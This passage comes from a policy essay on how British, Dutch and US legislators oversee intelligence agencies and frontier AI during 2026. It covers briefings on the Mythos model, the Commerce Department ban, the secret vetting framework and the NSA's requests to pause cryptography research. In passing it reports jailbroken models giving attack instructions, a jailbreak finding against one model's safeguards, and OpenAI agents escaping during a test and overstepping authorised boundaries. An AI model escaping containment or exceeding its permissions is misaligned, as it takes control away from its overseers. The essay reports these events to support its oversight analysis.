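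Progress on independence has been slower. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) confirmed in a written answer, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, that the department had agreed the extra resources and was reviewing the memorandum. Officials were still working with the committee on "the best operating model". In February an MP had asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence officers who mislead it. Jarvis (2026) replied on 1 April, also in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, that current arrangements "remain fit for purpose".

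Three months later, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, gave reason to doubt this. It found that MI5 had misled three courts about an informant accused of attacking his partner. MI5 had testified under oath that it had never confirmed or denied that the man worked for it, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he did, as ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reported. The journalist could contradict MI5's account after taking part in the conversation, but when MI5 briefs the ISC in private, there is usually no one who can do the same. The home secretary promised stronger oversight of MI5.

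The ISC has also helped decide what to keep secret in the government's papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, which the House of Commons demanded in February 2026. Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, wrote in November that more of the papers might go to the committee if they needed redactions to protect national security or international relations. This role lets a few legislators test the government's claim that a passage is too sensitive to publish. When an MP asked whether the new money would pay for legal advice on this work from outside the government, Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, said that the government does not comment on the committee's resourcing decisions, even though his department sets the committee's budget.

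### Should former officers do the checking?

A committee that needs expertise quickly can hire former agency staff. They already know the jargon and which records exist, and they can tell when an answer is evasive. A congressional aide told Zegart that members with military experience at least know the rank structure, so they can skip the basics and ask more precise questions. A former NSA engineer might have asked in 2007 how numbers got onto the alert list.

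But former officers may share the agency's assumptions about what is normal. They may have friends there or hope to return, and they usually need a clearance that the executive can take away. The congressional subcommittees that oversaw the CIA before 1975 were too comfortable with it and had a reputation for "benign neglect".

Some people move between security services and the committees that oversee them, in both directions. Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, led the Senate committee's investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. In its 2014 report, the committee rejected the agency's claims that harsh interrogation had produced intelligence that was unavailable by other means. George Tenet had been the same committee's staff director before he ran the CIA. In Britain, Lord West once headed Defence Intelligence and now sits on the Intelligence and Security Committee,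 which oversees it.

A committee should probably hire some former officers but avoid assigning them to oversee their old agency, as Jones's case suggests. It could also pair them with investigators or engineers who have never worked in intelligence, and require everyone in both groups to wait before taking a job with an agency they have overseen. The ISC's experience suggests that who employs the staff matters at least as much as their background. Its staff came under pressure because a department they were overseeing controlled their jobs and budget.

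### Overseers with their own technologists

Some countries have put technical experts in oversight bodies outside parliament. In Britain the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how the security services use surveillance powers, and a team of judges must approve the most intrusive warrants. A 2016 law also gave the Commissioner a Technology Advisory Panel of security-cleared scientists and engineers, first chaired by the statistician Bernard Silverman. The panel advises on how new technology changes the effect of surveillance powers and how to use them with less intrusion into privacy.

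This helps when an agency says that a less intrusive method is impossible, because the judges can ask someone who doesn't work for the agency. It helps less when nobody tells the panel about a problem. In 2019 MI5 told the Commissioner that it had been keeping intercepted data in a computer system without proper safeguards. The tribunal later found that the failings dated from at least 2014. Before MI5 disclosed this, judges had approved its warrants on the assumption that it was handling the data lawfully.

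The Dutch system gives a technologist more direct power. Since 2018, a three-member board called the TIB has had to approve a minister's permission before the services can use hacking, interception and other intrusive methods. Two members must be experienced judges, and the third seat has gone to technical specialists, beginning with Ronald Prins, who co-founded a cybersecurity company. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the operation cannot go ahead. A second body, the CTIVD, has its own technical staff and access to the services' computer systems, so it can check what a system did instead of relying on a description. It publishes reports for parliament, with secret annexes where necessary.

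The Dutch services complained that checking everything in advance slowed their work against hackers from countries such as Russia and China, whose targets and methods change quickly. The government proposed a temporary law that moved some control from the TIB to the CTIVD, which would supervise operations as they ran. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical member, resigned over the plan in 2022, arguing that it would leave little for a technical expert on the board to assess. The law, which took effect in 2024, also gave the CTIVD the power to stop some operations, so whether control became weaker depends largely on how closely its staff can follow an operation in progress.

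The British panel and the Dutch bodies do not work for legislators, who receive their findings but cannot direct their daily work. A parliamentary committee could use a few technologists of its own to read those findings critically and decide what to ask next. The ISC has one engineer among its members, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, and could now use its extra posts to hire several more.

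## What did legislators learn in 2026 about secret work on frontier AI?

In 2026 the NSA used and tested AI models that the public could not yet buy, and the White House began deciding when companies could release them. Members of Congress learned about this bit by bit, mostly from the companies and the press.

### April and May: the companies' briefings

In April Anthropic limited its new model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic named only 12 of them. The NSA was among the rest, according to a source quoted in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved in February to cut it off, after the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.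 The NSA did not respond to questions about Mythos, but its British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute.

Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings help ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions". At another briefing, members had watched jailbroken models (ones with their safeguards bypassed) explain how to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Andy Ogles said afterwards that "Congress is light years behind", and in July he wrote to OpenAI about its escaped agents.

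In May, Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos live to the committee's members. The members asked whether the company's legal dispute with the Pentagon was affecting other agencies' use of AI, including at the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, which reportedly lacked full access to the model. An aide told Government Executive that the session had "reinforced the urgency" of getting the best American models to federal agencies (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026).

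That may be good policy, but it is also what a company selling such a model would want the committee to conclude. A demonstration is weak evidence of how well a model works in general, because the company can choose the software and rehearse. A technical adviser could have asked how often Mythos fails, how much help it gets from engineers, and whether it could find flaws in a program the committee chose. But no adviser could have worked out from the demonstration what the NSA was doing with the model.

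Senators Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, the vice chairman and chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a briefing on Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner told Politico about the briefing but gave no details.

### Did Mythos break in?

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named Rudd as the source. Twelve days later an anonymous official gave the Associated Press a milder account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a test together, in which Mythos identified vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours. The official said this did not mean that Mythos could exploit them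 in that time.

A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an intruder into a system. Exploiting it means using the flaw to get in, and other defences may still keep the intruder away from anything secret. So a model could find hundreds of flaws in a network without reading any classified files.

The two accounts may not contradict each other. The official spoke only about what Mythos could do in the first few hours, and did not deny that it had broken in. Warner may have repeated Rudd's words exactly or made a careful description more dramatic, or Rudd may have used "broke into" loosely. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

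Warner had more access than almost anyone else in Congress, but other senators at the hearing had only a one-sentence summary of a private briefing. To settle the matter, a committee would need both the test report and someone who knew to ask whether the testers had obtained files or only a list of flaws. Members did not know which official had corrected the record, so they could not question that person.

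### The vetting order and the ban

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June to set up a system for vetting AI models. The system lets developers give the government access to what the order calls "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing", according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

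Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models. These were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The department gave no public explanation. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, reported that Amazon's researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon had alerted the government. Anthropic thought this had triggered the ban and disputed how serious the finding was. Members of Congress had heard none of this officially. Because the ban came the day after Warner's remark about classified systems, they could easily have guessed the wrong reason for it.

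On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They asked what risk the department had seen, what analysis it had done before acting and whether Anthropic's models could do anything that rival models could not. The last question mattered because more than 100 cybersecurity experts had told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they were right, banning one company's models would achieve little. The four members had expertise, as one of them, Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in AI, but they lacked the department's analysis.

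The members wanted answers by the end of the following week. On 26 June the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. The ban had lasted 18 days. The department does not appear to have published a reply to the House members.

On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Warner, tried again. They sent nine questions to six senior officials in a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. They described the security concern behind the ban as a narrow jailbreak finding. They also noted that on 26 June OpenAI had limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The senators asked about the standards for restricting a model, the legal powers involved, the role of each agency, including the NSA, and how a company could appeal. They argued that because Congress had delegated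 the power to control exports, the executive had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used that power.

In their seventh question, the senators asked what legal authority officials have for informally requesting changes to a model, perhaps with an implied threat of an export ban, and how they record such requests. There was reason to think officials made them. According to Duncan, officials had considered export controls earlier in the year because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and they held off once Anthropic withdrew that access. If a company complies with a request made by phone, there may be no document for a committee to ask for later.

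The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration does not appear to have published an answer. Warner may already have known some of the answers from secret briefings, but he could repeat them in public only if the administration disclosed them first.

### Rules that only the companies could read

On the day of the senators' letter, the White House announced that it had finished the vetting framework on time, but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. The June order classifies the test of a model's hacking abilities and the threshold at which a model counts as covered, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had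 already commented on a draft.

The next day a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to Washington to review it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Some in the industry were also uneasy. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), companies that had not been in the room might stay out of a voluntary scheme they knew little about.

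A columnist at Semafor thought the government might have little to hide, because it had not yet worked out how to evaluate such models. Some evidence supports this. An official called the framework complete on the Monday, but on the Tuesday the companies were reviewing what Forlini described as the current draft. If the rules are unfinished, though, legislators have reason to see them sooner, while they can still change them.

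On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a campaign group, filed Freedom of Information Act requests about the framework with the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. It wanted the text, the legal basis and the names of the participating companies, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It sued the agencies on 1 September, having received no substantive response, according to its motion for an injunction. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration in support.

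Protect Democracy argued that the records would lose much of their value within weeks because Congress had to decide whether to renew a law due to expire on 30 September. The law protected companies from liability when they shared information about security flaws, and the government said it needed those protections for Gold Eagle, a voluntary programme for reporting such flaws. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) also asked for the programme's terms. Without them, members would have to vote on renewing the protections without knowing exactly what companies had agreed to do in return, unless the administration had told them privately.

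Protect Democracy also claimed that the executive was now choosing which companies could release their products. The scheme is voluntary on paper, which makes the claim sound exaggerated, but the June ban had shown what could happen to a company outside it. Warner responded with the Secure AI Development Act, a bill that would replace voluntary access with compulsory review by the NSA and penalties for companies that refuse, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Compulsory review would give the NSA more information, but Congress would learn more only if the NSA also had to report its findings.

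### Britain's four questions

British MPs also asked about July's intrusion at Hugging Face. In the 4 September letter that challenged Matt Clifford's appointment, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, what the government thought the incident meant for British safety policy and what companies must report after such an event. It also asked how confident ministers were in developers' testing and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

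The committee wanted a reply by 18 September and said it would publish it, but no answers about the incident seem to have appeared.

The government's earlier position does not deal with such a case well. In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government believed in regulating the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before the point of use, so rules for users would not have applied. The phrase "vast majority" allows exceptions, and the committee was in effect asking whether frontier models should be one.

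The Commons Treasury Committee had more success with a security agency. On 25 June it wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, about frontier AI models, and the centre replied on 16 July. The committee published both letters on 2 September, as *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) and *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026). Other MPs waited nearly seven weeks to read the reply, but they and outside specialists can now check what the agency told the committee.

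### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

By the autumn Congress had also lost a public source of test results. The Commerce Department's testing centre had published reports on how safely AI systems performed, which gave legislators some evidence that did not come from a company or an intelligence agency. The centre then stopped publishing them, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

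The centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had unstable leadership and a small budget. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next one resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the centre's parent institute as acting director. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

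*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report by The Information that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

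Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and add to its small budget of $10 million a year. Neither side has pointed to a test result that changed because of the new arrangement. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it was never independent of the executive, but the White House is more directly involved in the policies that the centre's results might discredit.

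The end of publication probably matters more to legislators than the change in who the testers report to. Legislators can compare a published report with a company's claims whoever the testers work for, whereas secret results would be of no use to them even if the centre were fully independent. The informal arrangement could still hinder a committee that wants to know who decided to stop publishing, because Commerce could refer the committee to the White House, where the president can claim executive privilege over internal advice.

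### December: the NSA and encryption

The year's largest secret became public in early December. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei (2026) reported this on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adding that the secret had "held for months".

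The pauses had begun well before that. Anthropic had been holding back such research since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November, according to a Reuters report, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The public heard about it over roughly a week:

- On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on potential cryptographic breakthroughs.
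- On 2 December the NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.
- On 3 December The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request.
- On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, with no immediate threat to users.

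VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but called the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. If the report is right, the vetting scheme that the June order described as voluntary had become much closer to licensing. The senators would also have been right to ask in August about the NSA's role and the legal basis for informal requests.

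The NSA was considering going further. Under its proposals, people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. It was unclear whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

On 8 December the agency denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial could be true even if it had made such requests, since an agency can stop one line of research without slowing AI in general. A committee would have to ask specifically about requests to pause or narrow cryptography research, and for the date and legal basis of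 each.

### Whom could the government have told?

There were good reasons to keep some of this secret. Details of a weakness in encryption would help thieves and foreign spies until everyone had switched to stronger encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work. Officials also worried about panic, and the fall in bitcoin suggests that they were right to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was entitled to decide "who sees what when". The companies hand over unreleased models and do not want rivals to learn how those models work. Classifying the threshold for vetting also makes sense if publishing it would show an adversary which abilities worry the NSA most.

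These reasons justify keeping the mathematics and the test details from the public, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the text of an unclassified framework or to keep cleared legislators from knowing that the NSA had asked companies to stop research. Members had repeatedly offered to receive information in confidence. The senators suggested a classified annex, and in October the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on the use of AI in military operations (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

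The intelligence committees may have known about the pauses. VandeHei does not mention Congress among those who knew, but secret briefings would not necessarily leak. The committees have a right to be informed about intelligence activities, but it is debatable whether asking a company to stop a line of research is an intelligence activity or a form of regulation. If it is regulation, other committees normally oversee it.

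Most of the year's failures occurred because legislators lacked access to information. They asked precise questions about the ban, the framework and the missing reports, but the people who knew the answers did not share them publicly. Expertise mattered more when members watched the Mythos demonstration or tried to interpret Warner's remark, and it will matter again if Congress has to judge the NSA's plans for cryptography.

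Those plans have drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Foreign cryptographers at American companies could be barred from reading their own work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thinks the plan will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

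To weigh these drawbacks, legislators need to know how close anyone is to breaking encryption that people still use. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has reason to want to find new weaknesses first and keep them secret. A committee that wanted a second opinion would need cryptographers who have security clearances but do not work for the agency.

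## Does the gap lead to worse laws and weaker oversight?

Critics blame the knowledge gap for feeble hearings, for laws that don't achieve their purpose and for the lack of any general law on frontier AI. The last criticism is the weakest, since Congress has not passed such a law mainly because its members and the president disagree about what it should do. Ignorance does more damage when legislators question witnesses or write laws.

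### The Facebook hearings

The best-known example is from April 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress for two days after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook stayed in business when its users did not pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. Senator Brian Schatz asked about "emailing" within WhatsApp, which is a messaging service.

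The clips made senators look more ignorant than they were. Hatch had led a Republican task force on technology and may have been setting up another question. The format also made it hard to follow up. On the first day 44 senators had five minutes each, so one long answer from a witness could take up much of a senator's time, and the next senator usually changed the subject.

Some members did better. Ben Luján, then in the House, asked what data Facebook collected about people who had never joined, and Zuckerberg admitted that it collected some for security purposes.

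Senators' lack of access to information probably did more harm than their clumsy questions. In April Zuckerberg told them that users had "complete control" over who saw what they shared. In June The New York Times revealed that Facebook had given makers of phones and other devices access to users' data. The company later named 52 such firms in 747 pages of written answers to a House committee. Few senators could have asked about deals they had never heard of, but a good adviser might have suggested a general question, such as which other companies could retrieve users' data, and a written follow-up.

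### How a lack of expertise gets into a statute

Every technology law has to define what it covers, and legislators who can't write the definition must get it from someone else. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) compared bills in US state legislatures with drafts from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that businesses support. Legislators with fewer resources were more likely to copy the drafts, as were conservative legislators. These are correlations, but they are what one would expect if lobbyists do free work for allies who are short of staff.

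The June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, shows how hard definitions are. It would have required "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish assessments of their models' risks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Revenue is easy to check, but it measures a company's sales rather than what its models can do. A well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model before it sold anything. (California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure, so the drafters may simply have borrowed it from there.)

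In July the two members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to a co-sponsor quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. That is probably a better test, because developing a frontier model costs a lot whether or not anyone buys it. It could still miss a company that obtained another developer's model cheaply and made it more dangerous.

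Legislators who cannot settle the details can also leave them to an agency. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department's testing centre would certify the private auditors who check AI companies. Delegation works if the agency has the expertise that the legislature lacks, which is doubtful for a centre with little money and unstable leadership.

A legislature that distrusts the executive has a reason to write detailed laws, but it also needs the capacity to write them. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legislatures in conflict with the governor wrote more detailed laws, but mainly where legislators were well paid. Huber and Shipan used legislators' pay as a measure of capacity.

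Voluntary commitments require even less of a legislature, because it doesn't have to write statutory definitions or provide for inspectors. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended this approach in September, saying of AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His stated worry, that a moratorium would let China catch up, has little to do with whether Congress is able to write a rule. But whether companies police themselves well is partly a factual question, and a Speaker who knew how often their models had overstepped authorised boundaries could better judge it.

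Legislators may pass badly aimed bans for reasons other than ignorance. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. The Government Accountability Office found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had used the new offence only once. Websites had also moved abroad, where American police found it harder to gather evidence. The Justice Department had warned Congress before the vote that part of the bill would make some prosecutions more difficult. The bill still passed by 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, perhaps because few politicians want to explain a vote against a law on sex trafficking.

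### Why vague laws became riskier in 2024

For forty years, the US Congress could rely on courts to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court set that rule in *Chevron* in 1984 and overturned it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, especially when it rests on facts the agency knows well.

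Suppose a law requires companies to report serious incidents involving a "deployed" model, and a model escapes during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. An agency might argue that running a model on a company's own computers counts as deployment, while the company would argue that deployment means offering the model to customers. Under the old rule, the agency would have won if its reading was reasonable. Now the judge decides which reading is better, so the company has more reason to sue. Congress could settle the question by adding eight words to the statute, "including use or testing inside the developer's company", but someone there has to know that companies use powerful models internally before selling them.

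Judges can have a knowledge gap too. In an air pollution opinion issued the day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, instead of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The Court corrected the text, and the error did not decide the case.

A precise technical threshold can be out of date within a couple of years. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress cannot see far ahead. But the decision still allows Congress to expressly give an agency the power to define a term in a statute. Judges will then check mainly whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons.

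Congress might let an agency update the test for which AI models are dangerous, but specify in the law who must report, what they must report and whether internal use counts. Legislators need expertise to decide which details to delegate, because a lawsuit can depend on a word that seemed harmless in committee.

### Would better-informed members have passed an AI law?

If ignorance were the main obstacle to an AI law, briefing senators should have helped. In the summer of 2023, a bipartisan Senate group under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held three closed briefings "to get members up to speed", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. They included the first classified briefing for all senators devoted solely to AI. Nine forums with more than 150 experts followed, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy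 Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024).

The resulting 31-page roadmap of May 2024 proposed no specific legislation, The Washington Times (2024) noted. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reports that the Congress then in session ended without a major AI package.

This is only weak evidence that information makes no difference. Senators may have sat through the forums without learning much, and nobody knows what the Senate would have done without the briefings. Hickok and Rotenberg, who lead a group that campaigns on AI policy, argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that the mistake was to do so much of the work in private. Closed sessions may let senators admit what they don't know, but they also keep outsiders from hearing and correcting a misleading expert.

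The dispute over the Great American AI Act is better evidence for the rival explanation, that politics blocks action even when members are well informed. Ted Lieu, like Obernolte, has a technical degree (in computer science), but the House Democratic commission on AI that Lieu co-leads refused to support the draft. The commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*).

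Much of the opposition was to pre-emption, under which the federal law would override state laws on AI development for three years. The AFL-CIO (the main trade union federation) and the American Civil Liberties Union both objected. Members who understand the technology perfectly can still disagree about whether California should be free to regulate it. Pre-emption had already split the Republicans in 2025, so President Trump could not get a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, according to Everett (2025) in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*.

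Even if Congress agreed on a bill that restricted AI companies, Trump was likely to veto it. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican leaders in Congress were also divided. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted AI legislation to come from a committee chairman rather than from Obernolte, while the Senate leader, John Thune, was working on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

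The role of money is harder to isolate. *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, from the left-leaning outlet Raw Story, blames pressure from technology firms for Utah's 2025 decision to weaken disclosure rules it had passed a year earlier. Even if that is right, the firms may have bought influence, supplied persuasive information or both.

Congress can act on AI when members agree. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Members did not need to know how an image generator works to agree that publishing such images was wrong. The Act was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) as of 3 August, though the tracker covers only selected topics.

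Free advice from outside experts did, however, improve the frontier AI bill by giving Congress some of the expertise it lacked. The sponsors had released the June draft to collect comments. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought it "should not be passed" as written, and wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers (LawAI). Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act had narrower pre-emption and what Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called "strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The bill still did not reach a vote.

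### What has happened since September

By late September, an electricity measure was the only AI-related bill that looked as if it could pass before the midterm elections, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". The Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined worries about the technology with worries about electricity bills, so the answers do not show that voters wanted any particular AI law.

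On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, complained to the two candidates for majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly". His letter proposed a select committee on AI with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up, and rules for outside testing (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for compulsory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The other, Chuck Schumer, remained leader. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) put the new majority at 56 seats, 11 fewer than needed to override a veto.

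An AI law may still need the president's consent, but oversight does not. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that the Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas in both chambers on 3 January 2027. The House members who could only ask OpenAI for its logs in August will then belong to a majority that can demand them. If their questions are still weak after that, it will be much harder to blame a lack of access.

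### Experiments with politicians

Researchers have tested more directly whether information changes what politicians do, by giving it to a randomly chosen group of them. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, is the largest such test of actual policy and involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies, valued studies with larger samples more highly and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings.

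A second experiment covered 1,818 municipalities. The researchers invited a random group of mayors to a short session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, they checked which towns were sending the letters. Learning about the research raised the chance that a town sent them by 10 percentage points, or roughly a third.

That is a large effect for one short session, but reminder letters are easy to adopt because they cost little, bring in money, and can be ordered by a mayor without winning a vote. The result probably applies much better to small technical fixes, such as adding internal use to a definition, than to a dispute over whether federal law should override state law.

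Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) is closer to the situation in Congress. In a US state legislature, staff briefed randomly selected members on particular bills, and those members were more likely than the others to cosponsor the bills. However, cosponsoring is a small commitment, and the study covered only one legislature. The experiment shows that legislators will listen to staff they have reason to trust, which is useful when deciding whether to hire more of them. It is weaker evidence of how legislators would vote when their party's leaders wanted the opposite.

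*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports an experiment in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails offered expert information, some told a story, and others gave a plain message. Legislators engaged about as much with the stories as with the expert information, and more with either than with the plain message. The researchers measured engagement by whether legislators followed links or showed interest in a webinar, so the experiment shows how to get a busy office's attention but not whether the emails led to better laws.

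Information can also fail to persuade. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish local politicians to interpret figures on how well public and private providers performed. The politicians often misread figures that went against their views on privatisation. More evidence made this worse, because they relied even more on their prior attitudes. By contrast, American state and local policymakers in Nathan Lee's survey experiment, *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

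The two results may differ because the Danish politicians had to work out what a table meant, while Lee told the Americans what experts had concluded. If so, a committee that receives thousands of pages of company logs may interpret them to fit its members' opinions, unless someone it trusts explains what they contain.

Learning what voters think can also change how legislators vote. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state House's 70 members the results for their districts. Those members were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Unlike most of these studies, this one measured a real vote, but the information concerned public opinion rather than whether the policy would work. A member of Congress who saw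 a poll on AI might still vote for a popular bill that contained a useless definition.

These experiments suggest that information changes decisions most when the decision is simple, the source is trusted and the information doesn't conflict with a strong loyalty. None of them tests whether a better-informed national legislature writes better technology laws.

### Capacity and oversight

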